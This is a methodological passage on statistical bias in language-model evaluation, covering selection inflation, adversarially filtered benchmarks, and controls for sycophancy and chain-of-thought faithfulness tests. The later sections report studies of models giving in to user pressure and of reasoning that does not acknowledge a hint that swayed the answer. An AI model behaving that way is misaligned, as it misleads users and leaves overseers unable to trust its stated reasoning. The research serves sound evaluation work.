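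The evaluator must also estimate R, and estimates from few runs tend to be too high. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA level, Mustahsan and colleagues got 0.43 from two runs and 0.30 from 64. An average of two runs still contains noise, which looks like a real difference between questions. Wang corrects for this by subtracting the remaining noise, and warns that adding questions does not remove the error. An evaluator who skips the correction will expect too little regression.

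### The best of several candidates

Choosing the top scorer among several prompts or models favors luck in a different way. Suppose K candidates are equally good, and each score has an independent normal error with the same standard error. The winner is then simply the luckiest candidate, and

inflation = standard error × m(K),

where m(K) is the expected maximum of K independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

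For two draws, we can work out m(2) by hand. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them. The expected average is 0 and the expected distance is 2/√π, so m(2) = 1/√π, or 0.56. For more candidates, we can compute the value numerically. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for 16. They also warn against a common approximation, √(2 ln K), which gives 1.67 for four candidates, more than 60% too high.

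The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n items is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 70% accuracy on 100 items, it is 4.6 percentage points. The best of four equally good prompts would seem almost 5 points better than it is, and the best of 16 about 8 points better. With 1,600 items, the standard error is a quarter as large, and the inflation among 16 prompts falls to about 2 points. The inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates, and even with 1,000 candidates, m(K) is only about 3.2 standard errors.

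These figures assume independent errors, but candidates usually answer the same items. An easy set of items raises every score and does not help one candidate beat another. If the errors have a correlation r, we can split each into a part that all the candidates share and a part of its own, and only the second part affects who wins. The inflation becomes

standard error × √(1 − r) × m(K).

With r = 0.5, the 8 points fall to about 6. An r of 0.5 is realistic for some prompt searches. Hu and Tang had language models rewrite their own instructions and compared each rewrite with the current version. Between 40% and 56% of the noise variance in these comparisons was common to all the rewrites.

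Real candidates also differ in quality, which reduces the inflation. Let s be the standard deviation of their true accuracies and e the standard error due to each candidate's own noise. The winner's expected lead over the average candidate is √(s² + e²) × m(K). By the reliability formula, a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real and the rest is luck, so the whole lead is luck when the candidates are equally good. If s and e are both 4.6 points, the best of 16 leads by about 11 points, half of it real.

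Hu and Tang tested this division on 600 extra items, repeatedly splitting them into one part for choosing the best rewrite and another for measuring it. Across nine settings, the predicted real share of the winner's lead differed from the observed share by 0.06 on average. With 16 items for choosing, the observed real share ranged from 1% to 51%, and in their later experiments, prompts chosen on so few items scored 13 to 20 points above their held-out accuracy. The normal model overestimated the real share where a few rewrites were disastrous, because such rewrites increase the spread of true quality but are too poor to be chosen as the best. On a leaderboard, each entry counts as a candidate.

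Even with a single candidate, the measured effect can be inflated if the candidate must pass a threshold. Suppose a new prompt lowers accuracy by 4.6 points, the standard error of the measured change is also 4.6 points, and an engineer adopts the prompt only if it appears to help. About 84% of the time, the test correctly shows a decline. In the other 16%, the noise averages 1.53 standard errors, or 7 points, so the harmful prompt appears to raise accuracy by an average of 2.4 points. The bias comes from considering only the cases that passed, since the measurement itself was unbiased.

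### What a rerun removes

Rerunning the winner on the same items removes only the part of its inflation that came from generation noise. The reliability argument shows how much remains:

inflation after the rerun = original inflation × item variance / (item variance + generation variance).

Both variances refer to the noise that is a candidate's own, since the shared part does not affect the choice.

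It matters whether noise is a model's own or shared between models. In Wang's online table of results for SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software repair tasks, one model's score has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the part from item sampling is 1.8 points. (Standard errors combine through their squares, so the parts do not add up directly.) For the difference between two models on the same tasks, the standard error is 1.9 points, but the item-sampling part is only 0.22. Mostly the same tasks are hard for both models, so an easy draw of tasks raises both scores and has little effect on the difference.

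These figures imply that the winner among 16 equally good models of this kind would have a score inflated by about 2.4 points. A rerun on the same tasks would remove nearly all of this inflation, because item sampling accounts for only about 1% of the variance between the models' scores. The winner's new score would still be uncertain by 1.8 points as a measure of performance on new tasks, but selection would have raised it very little.

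On other tests, a rerun would leave more of the inflation. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Wang found that the standard error between models from item sampling was typically less than half that from generation, so up to a fifth of the inflation would remain. On the 164 programming problems of HumanEval, averaging away generation noise cut the standard error for typical pairs of models from about 4 points to 1 or 2, which implies that between 6% and 25% would remain. These figures are for comparisons between models, and prompts tuned on particular items could have more item-sampling noise.

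At a lower temperature, the winning score can owe just as much to luck, but a rerun on the same questions will mostly repeat that luck. The rerun can then be useless as a check. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right varies uniformly between 0 and 1. At the normal temperature, the variance of the score on a single question is 1/4, of which 1/12 comes from the choice of question and 1/6 from generation. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is always right on half the questions and wrong on the other half. Generation noise disappears, but the variance from the choice of question rises to 1/4, so the total is unchanged. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, which asks models to predict what short programs do. The total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from generation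 at 0.8 and from the sampling of questions at 0.2.

Averaging many answers per question before choosing has the same limit, because it reduces only the noise from generating answers. In Miller's uniform example, two answers per question reduce the variance by a third and four by half, but no number of answers reduces it by more than two-thirds. Adding questions also reduces the noise from sampling questions. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, with 400 answers in total, 100 questions with four answers each give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 answers each, if the variance between questions is five times the variance between answers to the same question.

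### When the bias is zero

All of these cases follow from one identity. Let "chosen" equal 1 if the researchers select a candidate and 0 if they don't. The noise in the candidate's reported score averages zero over all possible outcomes. Among the outcomes in which they select it, the average noise is

covariance of noise and chosen / probability of being chosen.

This is the inflation, and it is zero when the covariance is zero. That can happen in several ways:

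- The selection is free of noise, as when an evaluator picks items by subject or publication date.
- The selection uses noisy data, but their noise is independent of the noise in the outcome. If an evaluator keeps the questions that model A failed and then tests model B on them, A's bad luck does not affect B's answers. B may score lower because the questions are hard, but that is a true property of the selected questions.
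- The reported score comes from a fresh measurement, with new items as well as new answers if the claim goes beyond the items used for selection.

The bias is usually smaller when the choice depends only partly on the estimates. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) bounds the bias using the mutual information between the choice and the estimates, a measure of how much knowing one reveals about the other. For normal errors, the bias is at most the standard error times √(2 × information), so it is zero if the choice reveals nothing about the estimates. A choice among K candidates can carry at most ln K units of information, which gives √(2 ln K) again, this time as an upper limit. With 16 candidates, 100 items and 70% accuracy, the limit is about 11 points, compared with the 8 expected from independent errors.

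Fresh data help only if the new measurement is unbiased. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one. A standard method, which used a statistical model to predict who would find work where, still estimated employment gains of about 60%. Splitting the data does not reliably solve this problem, because models fitted to separate halves can make the same systematic mistakes, and the method picks an assignment that those mistakes make look good. An automatic grader that overrates long answers would create a similar problem in a prompt search. The winning prompt would probably be one that produces long answers, and its score would stay too high however many new items it was tested on.

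## What happens when test items are chosen by a noisy measurement?

The clearest measured case of circular selection among test items comes from image recognition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs labeled by the objects they show, and researchers have long ranked image models by their accuracy on its test images. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a second test, ImageNet-v2, by repeating the original procedure with new photographs. They wanted to know whether models could recognize objects in general or were only good at one heavily used test. Models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, although the team had tried to make the two sets equally difficult.

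Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of this drop to the matching itself.

### Matching new images to old ones

To build the original ImageNet, researchers collected candidate photographs from image search engines and sites like Flickr, then paid annotators to pick out the ones that contained a given object, such as a goldfish. An image's selection frequency is the share of annotators who pick it. Images with a low selection frequency tend to be confusing or mislabeled, and models do worse on them, so the researchers kept only images with a high selection frequency.

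Recht and colleagues gathered new candidates from Flickr, showed most of them to ten annotators each, and measured a sample of the old images in the same way. For each kind of object, they then drew ten new images that matched the distribution of selection frequencies among the old ones. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish images had selection frequencies between 60% and 80%, they took four new goldfish images from that range.

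Ten annotators give only a rough reading of the share of all annotators who would pick an image. If that share is 60%, a group of ten will give a reading of 80% or more about one time in six. The errors average zero for any single image, but not among the images that a researcher selects based on their readings.

### The same reading in two pools

Engstrom and colleagues use two piles of coins to explain the problem. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and looks for coins in pile B that match those in pile A. About one fair coin in a thousand lands heads ten times in a row, so a large pile contains many matches. The matched coins have the same ten results as the rigged ones, but will land heads only half the time if the person flips them again.

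The same thing happens with images. Suppose an old image and a new candidate both have a measured selection frequency of 75%. The old image comes from a pool that earlier annotators had already screened, where most images have high selection frequencies, so its true frequency is probably above 75%. The new image comes from a pool of unscreened Flickr candidates, most of which have lower frequencies, so its true frequency is probably below 75%. The best estimate for each image regresses toward the mean of its own pool, so the old image probably has a higher true frequency than the new one.

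Engstrom and colleagues worked out the size of the error in a simplified model. They assumed that true selection frequencies follow the beta distribution Beta(α, β) among the Flickr candidates and Beta(α + 1, β), which has a higher mean, among the old images. A researcher who matches on readings from n annotators accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to

how common its reading is among old images / how common its reading is among candidates.

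For a candidate that k annotators picked, this ratio is proportional to k + α. An image with true frequency s gets ns picks on average, so its chance of acceptance is proportional to ns + α. With perfect readings, it would be proportional to s alone. If α is 2 and there are ten annotators, an image with a true frequency of 80% is only 2.5 times as likely to be accepted as one with 20%, instead of four times.

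The new set then has the distribution

n/(n + α + β) × old images + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr candidates.

The matched set is a blend of the pool the researcher wanted to imitate and the pool that supplied the images. The weight on the old images is the reliability of an n-annotator reading among the candidates. With α = β = 2, ten annotators give a blend of 71% old images and 29% unscreened Flickr. Forty annotators reduce the Flickr share to 9%, and no finite number reduces it to zero. In this example, the true frequencies average 60% for the old images and 50% for the candidates, so a set matched with ten annotators has a true average of about 57%, although its readings average 60%.

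### Why the original readings hid the fault

Recht and colleagues compared the two finished sets and found that annotators had picked the old images 71% of the time and the new ones 73%, so the new images looked slightly easier. But they had chosen the new images to match the old ones on these same measurements. Any luck that helped an image into the set also raised the average, so the comparison would have shown a good match however poor the images really were.

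Engstrom and colleagues therefore collected new readings. They showed annotators grids of 48 photographs that mixed old images, new images, other Flickr candidates and a few controls, without saying which was which. Forty annotators saw each image. They picked the old images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%, so the new images went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the new study admitted only annotators with good records, paid more and put more good images in each grid. Those changes applied equally to both sets, so they are unlikely to explain the gap.

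Engstrom and colleagues showed that the original data also contain the error. They repeated the matching with five annotators per candidate and held out the rest. Among the five used for matching, the average selection frequency was 71% for both the old images and the new selection. Among the held-out annotators, it was still 71% for the old images but 69% for the new ones.

In another experiment, they changed only the pool, using four held-out annotators to remove the worst Flickr candidates before running the same five-annotator matching on the rest. The resulting set had almost the same average reading as one drawn from the full pool, but models scored about 3 points higher on it. If the readings had captured the images' true quality, the choice of pool should not have affected the scores.

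### How much of the drop remained

To estimate how much the 4.5-point gap in selection frequency affected model accuracy, Engstrom and colleagues gave more weight to new images with high selection frequencies until the weighted set matched the old images' distribution of selection frequencies. They then recalculated each model's score. With uncorrected selection frequencies from 40 annotators, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 5.7.

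That figure was still too high, because 40 annotators also give noisy readings and matching on them repeats the original mistake on a smaller scale. The jackknife, a standard statistical correction, estimates this bias by recomputing the result leaving out one annotator at a time. It reduced the drop to 4.6 points. The researchers then fitted a model of the true selection frequencies, treating each reading as a noisy sample from them, and got a drop of 3.6 ± 1.5 points, compared with the original 11.7 ± 1.0. By this estimate, about 8 of the 11.7 points came from the matching.

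The direction of the error is well established, since the new readings and the old data both show it. Its exact size depends on assumptions about the true frequencies, and the original experiment had too few annotators to check the final estimate. The remaining 3.6 points could include both real weakness in the models and further errors in the matching. For example, some annotators pick more images than others regardless of what the images show, and the fitted model does not account for this.

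The correction also changed the estimate of how much progress on ImageNet carries over to new images. In the original comparison, a model that gained 1 point on ImageNet gained about 1.1 on the new test, which suggested that researchers had not simply been tuning models to the old images. After the correction, the gain was 1.01 ± 0.09 points, so progress still carried over, but there was no longer clear evidence that it was larger on the new images.

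### Benchmarks built from a model's failures

Language benchmarks often select items by whether a model got them wrong, which is an even cruder measurement. In adversarial filtering, a benchmark builder runs one or more models on candidate items and discards the ones they answer correctly. In a related method, people write new questions and submit only those that a model answers incorrectly. Builders use these methods because strong models soon score close to 100% on ordinary tests, which then can't distinguish between them.

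The filtering model's score on such a test is too low by construction. If the builder keeps only the items the model failed, the model scores 0% in the filtering run, however capable it is. A rerun removes the part of this penalty due to bad luck, but not the part due to the model's particular weaknesses, as seems to have happened with MMLU-Pro.

Related models can lose points too, even if the builder never ran them. Models trained on similar data or built from the same base tend to make similar mistakes, so if one fails a question, the other is more likely to fail it, even on a rerun.

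Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects on an earlier generation of language models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used each of 18 models in turn as the filter on four tests of reading and common sense. For each filter, they trained many simple classifiers to answer the questions from the model's internal representations of them. They removed the questions that most of the classifiers answered correctly, and repeated the process until few more could be removed. They then scored all 18 models on the remaining questions. For the model used as the filter, they scored a separately trained copy, so chance events in the filtering run could not directly lower its score.

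Stronger filters generally left harder questions. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full set. None scored above 45% on the questions left after the strongest filter, and guessing gives about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed from one filter to the next. Some of this was probably noise, since Phang and colleagues point out that a few questions can reorder the models when all the scores lie within a narrow range. But when the filter was built from a model's own base model, almost all the models fell several places, except the weakest, which had no room to fall, and none rose. Noise does not explain this, because random reordering would have moved some of the middling models up.

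Phang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in ANLI, a test whose writers tried to fool a particular model. In the second and third rounds, that model was RoBERTa-Large. Most other models scored no better than chance on those questions, but RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance. A model that did not know the answers would score at chance, so this suggests that the writers had found questions that RoBERTa-Large reliably got wrong. Phang and colleagues could examine only two target models this way, and they treat the result as suggestive.

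Filters also pick up errors in the answer key. A good model is marked wrong on a question with a wrong key, so a filter that selects failures will keep that question. Five people had labeled each question in MNLI and in a similar test, SNLI. They agreed less often on the questions that survived filtering, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed. Some of these questions may be truly difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong official answer.

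### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a prominent benchmark, used a filter of this kind. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI assembled it from questions by nearly 1,000 experts. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (*Nature*, 2026) describes the process. Before experts could submit a question, software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it contained no image. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. About 13,000 questions passed, out of more than 70,000 attempts, and human reviewers reduced these to a public set of 2,500 and a private set.

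Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, reported these scores at launch:

| Model | Used in the filter? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | No | 8.5% |
| o3-mini, high setting (text questions only) | No | 13.4% |

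The four filtering models had failed every exact-answer question in the set but scored above zero when tested again, as expected from regression to the mean. Phan and colleagues attribute these scores to noise in the models' answers and to guessing on multiple-choice questions. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so random guessing on those alone could give a total score of up to about 5%. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design" and warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress."

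The filter makes some comparisons in the table unfair. DeepSeek-R1 scored half a point higher than o1, but the question writers had excluded exact-answer questions that o1 got right and had not done the same for DeepSeek-R1. The difference is also within the margin of error, and the two models did not answer the same set of questions. But Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which were not used in the filter, also scored very low, which suggests that most of the questions were hard for models of that period in general.

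Later scores are too high for noise near zero to explain. The *Nature* account gives 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25.3% for GPT-5. An online article also called *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) put Gemini 3 Pro at the top of the public leaderboard in March 2026 with 38.3%, and newer models have probably passed that since. The filter may exaggerate the gap between these models and o1, because it lowered o1's score. But four of the six filtering models came from OpenAI, so if OpenAI's models share weaknesses, the filter also lowered the score of GPT-5, another OpenAI model, which still scored 17 points more than o1.

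Errors in the answer key are a more serious concern. Every model in the filter would fail a question whose official answer was wrong, and reviewers did not have to verify a question's full solution if that would take more than five minutes. After two rounds of checks and corrections, the benchmark's makers estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4% of the public questions. They do not estimate how much of this disagreement comes from the filter, and some would exist in any test this specialized. The private set can show whether developers have tuned a model to the public questions, but it does not solve this problem, because its original questions went through the same filter.

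### Leaving the filtering models out

Defenders of filtering can reply that its purpose is to find hard questions, and that it succeeds. Nobody claims that a score on Humanity's Last Exam represents a model's accuracy on ordinary exam questions. If the comparison leaves out the models used for filtering, the test fairly measures how well other models answer these particular questions. Phang and colleagues similarly recommend that researchers test a wide range of models and avoid using the filtering models to measure a test's difficulty.

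This defense works for models unrelated to the filter but less well for related ones, as the fall in rankings showed. It does not fix wrong answer keys. It also has a practical drawback, because builders usually filter with the strongest models available, which are the ones readers most want compared.

Builders can at least check for a remaining bias. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did so for *JMedEthicBench*, a Japanese test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests. They started with 3,350 harmful questions, put them to five models and kept the 1,935 that at least two of the models refused. They then built longer conversations from these questions and rated each model's safety from 1 to 10. Since the filter kept questions that those five models tended to refuse, it could have helped them instead of hurting them, and their families might look safer than they are.

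Liu and colleagues compared 15 models from the five families with three general-purpose models from other developers. The outside models averaged 6.17. The Claude and GPT families scored much higher, at 8.81 and 8.75. Qwen scored about the same as the outside models, at 6.27, and Gemini and DeepSeek scored lower, at 5.66 and 5.62. Treating each model as one observation, Liu and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.30). They conclude that Claude and GPT models scored well because they are safer, not because of the filter.

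The evidence for this is limited. With only three outside models, the test could easily miss a real bias, and the 95% range for the difference was 0.03 to 2.11 points in favor of the filtering families. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They also note that without Claude and GPT, the remaining filtering families average 5.96, slightly below the outside models. But those two families had the highest scores, and removing the top scorers from only one group would lower its average even if the filter had helped every family in it.

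Only one model, Claude Sonnet 4, appeared in both the filter and the final test. It scored 9.06, lower than Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36, and Liu and colleagues count this as evidence against an advantage from being in the filter. But Opus 4.1 may be the safer model, so it could have scored higher even if the filter had raised Sonnet 4's score.

Comparing families in this way cannot separate the filter's effect from real differences in safety. The 1,415 discarded questions could help. If Liu and colleagues built conversations from those too, they could check whether the filtering families' lead over outside models of similar safety was larger on the kept questions than on the full set. The study of MMLU-Pro's filter made this kind of comparison.

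## What happens when only items with a certain first answer are tested again?

Some evaluations ask a question twice and use the first answer to decide which questions count. Sycophancy tests, which measure how readily a language model gives in to a user, often work this way. The evaluator keeps the questions that the model first answered correctly, objects to each answer, and counts how often the model abandons it. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) defines one of its measures like this. The usual result is

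flip rate = share of right first answers that become wrong the second time.

The flip rate would usually be above zero even if nobody objected. In the earlier 1,000-item example, about 100 of the model's 600 right answers changed to wrong ones on the second run, a flip rate of 17% without any objection. To find the effect of the objection, the evaluator has to subtract the flip rate that would have occurred without it.

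### Asking again without pressure

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 200 trivia questions and continued the same conversations in several ways. The model's first answers were right for 119 questions and wrong for 81.

| User's second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A request to answer again, but to change the answer only if sure it was wrong | 5 (4%) | 0 |
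| "Again, briefly." | 12 (10%) | 4 (5%) |
| An objection that offers no other answer | 71 (60%) | 12 (15%) |

Without the objection, the model would still have lost between 4% and 10% of its right answers, so the objection added 50 to 55 percentage points. The two controls differ because a request to answer again can itself affect the answer. The longer control discouraged changes, so its baseline is probably too low. Tran also ran the model at temperature zero, so there was little generation noise to measure with either control.

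Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, avoided the wording problem. They replayed conversations that contained a question, the model's answer, and a user message made up of a sentence of pressure and a request for a final answer. In the control, they deleted only the sentence of pressure. They ran about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On long arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers in the control. An ordinary flip rate would have counted all of those changes as giving in to pressure.

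A model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it, so fresh samples would have been the wrong control here. Huang and Zhang planted answers that a model gave only occasionally. The model switched back to its usual answer about half as often as independent draws would have when the planted answer was a bare verdict, and at most 40% as often when a paragraph of reasons was attached. The rerun formula given earlier assumes independent attempts, so it will usually predict too many changes in a conversation.

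To make the first answer depend less on luck, Huang and Zhang asked each model 21 times whether the action in each of 240 short stories was wrong or acceptable, and normally planted an answer from the majority side as the model's first answer. When they planted the model's rarer answer instead, nine of ten models moved back toward their usual one by 33 to 77 percentage points after the user stated an opposing opinion, almost regardless of how the user worded it. Huang and Zhang conclude that flips from rare answers mostly measure regression toward the model's usual answers, not deference. A test that uses whatever answer the model gives first will include some of these flips.

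Sycophancy remains even when the model's answers don't vary by chance. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 21 times to most of the stories, and on those an opposing opinion still raised its flip rate by 17.5 percentage points over the control. On the ten stories where its answers were least settled, the increase was 92 points. In the three models that opinions affected most, stories with settled answers accounted for about half of the total effect because there were so many of them.

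If a study has no control, readers can still roughly check whether noise explains the changes by comparing the number of items that went from right to wrong with the number that went from wrong to right. When two answers are independent draws, an item with success rate p has probability p(1 − p) of changing in each direction. Noise alone should therefore produce about as many losses as gains over a whole test, as with the web page agent, which had 24 of each. The percentage of right answers lost can still differ from the percentage of wrong answers corrected, because the number of right first answers usually differs from the number of wrong ones.

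*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found that, in two models, pushback flipped 41.8% and 43.1% of right answers but corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of wrong ones. Noise alone could produce those rates only if each model gave wrong first answers more than three times as often as right ones.

Some researchers try to exclude lucky first answers with stricter screening. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) keeps only questions that the model still answers correctly after the options change places. This helps less than one might expect. If true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model tested again will fail a third of the items it got right once and a quarter of those it got right twice. The study also counts a question as flipped if any of the wrong opinions put to the model changes its answer, so the answer has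 more than one opportunity to change by chance.

### Twenty answers instead of one

Using a single reply to each objection can hide sycophancy as well as exaggerate it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, sampled 20 replies per item. They point out that if a model gives in 20% of the time, its most probable reply is still to keep its answer. A test that uses only that reply will record a sycophancy rate of 0%.

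Gupta and colleagues also warn against pooling right and wrong first answers. Their follow rate is how often the model's final answer matches the user's suggestion, whether the suggestion is right or wrong. In one condition, Qwen2.5-3B followed a wrong suggestion 43.5% of the time when its first answer was right, and a right suggestion 77.8% of the time when its first answer was wrong. If 80% of first answers were right, the pooled rate would be about 50%. If only 20% were right, it would be about 71%, even though the model had not changed. They recommend reporting the rates for right and wrong first answers separately.

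The SycEval benchmark had reported more sycophancy when the objection came before the model's answer than when it came after. An audit of SycEval found two main confounds, both in the prompt templates rather than in the selection of items. At the two mildest levels of objection, only the "before" template named an alternative answer. Naming one raised the follow rate by 14 to 50 points. When both templates named one, the timing effect reversed in three of five comparisons.

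The other confound was where the instruction about answer format appeared. On the same items, moving it from the objection to the question raised one model's rate of giving in by 19 points and lowered another's by 8. More samples or new questions would not have removed either confound.

Every condition in the audit includes an objection or a suggestion, so the audit cannot show how many answers would have changed without one. Its comparisons between templates are more reliable than its absolute rates, because both templates start from the same items and first answers.

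### Retrying only the wrong answers

Self-correction tests measure whether a model can find and fix its own mistakes. Some early studies used the answer key to decide which answers the model should revise. The model never reconsidered an answer that was already right, so its accuracy could not fall. In the 1,000-item example, a model that retries its 400 failures gets about 100 of them right, so its accuracy rises from 60% to 70% even though it has not detected any errors itself.

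Jie Huang and colleagues (not the Huang of the replay study) challenged such results in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024), finding that models rarely improved their reasoning without outside feedback. Tran's later results with small models agree. Of the 81 answers that were still wrong after one request to answer again, further requests had corrected two by the fifth turn. Starting a new chat corrected none, but this is weak evidence because a model at temperature zero will tend to repeat its first answer. When the user supplied the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the wording, but this doesn't show that the model can correct itself.

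At least one newer model corrects itself. Huang and Zhang tested six models on arithmetic problems, where they could check the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 visibly reworked the problem in 15% of its control replies. It did so in 70% to 91% of replies under four of the six polite forms of pressure, and about nine in ten of those replies ended on the correct side. When a user stated an opposing opinion, replies with new calculations accounted for 29.7 points of the increase in flips, and replies without them accounted for 2.2 points.

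For Claude Haiku 4.5, by contrast, most of the increase in flips came from replies with no visible calculation, and the model abandoned right answers more often than wrong ones. A single flip rate would not distinguish Sonnet's corrections from the right answers Haiku abandoned. Before crediting a review step with an improvement, an evaluator should give the model a plain second attempt as a control, and apply both procedures to right answers as well as wrong ones.

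### Keeping the cases where a hint seems to work

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. A common test adds a hint to the question, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is D". Researchers keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer and check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint.

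Some of those switches would have happened without the hint. In such a case there is no influence to acknowledge, but the test still marks the reasoning as unfaithful. If a share c of the switches is due to chance, and the model never credits the hint for them, then

measured rate = (1 − c) × rate among switches the hint really caused.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives figures we can use to estimate c. Models switched answers about 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or small changes in the prompt, compared with about 10% to 30% when reasoning models saw a hint. In the worst case, 5% against 10%, half of the switches would be accidental. But an accidental switch can land on any option, and if only a third land on the hinted one, the worst case falls to about one in six.

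DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged the professor's influence in 59% of its switches. If one in six switches were accidental, excluding them would raise this to 71%. The comparable DeepSeek model without that training acknowledged the influence in only 7% of its switches. Accidents would have to make up 88% of the second model's switches to explain the gap, so it is very unlikely to be an artifact of selection.

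The share of items selected by accident can be much larger when researchers sample answers with more randomness. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, kept problems that a model first got wrong, then got right after a hint that its reasoning did not mention. The models solved 59% of these problems in a single fresh attempt without the hint. When given two fresh attempts, one model failed both on only 25% of its problems, and the other on 29%.

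The selection favors problems the model solves only some of the time, because a problem must be hard enough for the model to fail once and easy enough for it to succeed later. Angdembay and colleagues therefore treat their label as describing one sampled answer, not as proof that the model needed the hint.

A large number of cases does not solve this problem. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models on 498 questions, running each question once without a hint and then with six kinds of hint. It kept 10,276 cases in which the model switched answers, about 29% of the hinted runs. All six hinted runs are compared with the same no-hint answer, so one unusual answer can affect six comparisons.

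Switches to options that nobody hinted at give a way to estimate the accidents. Suppose a question has n options, and the model's original answer was not the hinted one. An accidental switch can go to the hinted option or to any of n − 2 others. If those others together attract a share q of the answers, and accidents favor no option, then about

q / (n − 2)

of the answers would have moved to the hinted option by chance. Chen and colleagues (2025) make a correction of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*.

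*Check My Work?* (Arvin, 2025) reports both kinds of switch for 14,042 four-option questions, compared with answers to a prompt without suggestions. GPT-4.1 switched to an option the user had mentioned 6.2% of the time and to another option 1.7% of the time. By the formula, about 0.9 points of the 6.2 are due to chance. The smaller GPT-4.1 nano switched 18.8% and 2.8% of the time, respectively, which leaves about 17 points after the correction. The corrected figures are rough because some of Arvin's prompts mentioned two options and because accidental switches tend to favor plausible answers.

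Arvin also compared accuracy on all the questions, without selecting them by first answer. Mentioning wrong answers lowered GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy by up to 15 points, and mentioning the right one raised it by up to 14.7.

Selecting items by their first answer biases the results less when the questions are open-ended. *CRoS* (2026) asks open-ended questions with hints that suggest a wrong answer, and keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The model may still answer wrongly by accident when retested, but it is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

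### Two versions of a model

Developers who compare an old model with a new one often list the items that changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Some of these changes are only generation noise. *Beyond the Mean* separates them with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error would produce:

index = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / standard error of the difference.

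A value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as a reliable change. The standard error is calculated from the spread of the item scores and their reliability. The study used 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, and each model answered each question ten times. It compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 with Qwen 3, each with about 8 billion parameters.

Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5, but this small gain combined 306 items that improved with 254 that got worse. The Llama comparison also shows that single answers are unreliable. When the study took one answer from each version, 329 items appeared to change, but a quarter of these (83) showed no reliable change over ten answers. Comparing single answers also failed to detect 179 of the 425 items that did change reliably.

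In the Llama pair, 454 of the analyzed items had an old accuracy of 20% or less. Of these, 163 improved reliably and none got worse. Of the 187 items with an old accuracy of 80% or more, 105 got worse and none improved. Some of this contrast comes from how the study chose its items. It dropped items on which both versions scored 0% or both scored 100%, so an item that started at 0% stayed in the analysis only if it had improved. Items near 0% also have little room to get worse.

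Generation noise explains very little of the change. The average of ten answers had a reliability of about 0.97 for both Llama models. By the formula given earlier, noise should raise an item that scored 0% by only about 1 point on average. But the median change among items that changed reliably was 50 points in the Llama pair and 90 in the Qwen pair.

Regression to the mean still occurs in Galton's sense, but most of it comes from real differences between the versions, not from luck in sampling their answers. The opposite losses in physics and law, described earlier, also suggest that the new training changed what each model could do.

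A weakness of the index is that it uses the same standard error for every item, although answers vary most on items with a success rate near 50%. If both versions had a true success rate of exactly 50% on an item, their scores would still differ by at least two answers out of ten about half the time, and a difference of that size counts as a reliable change in either pair.

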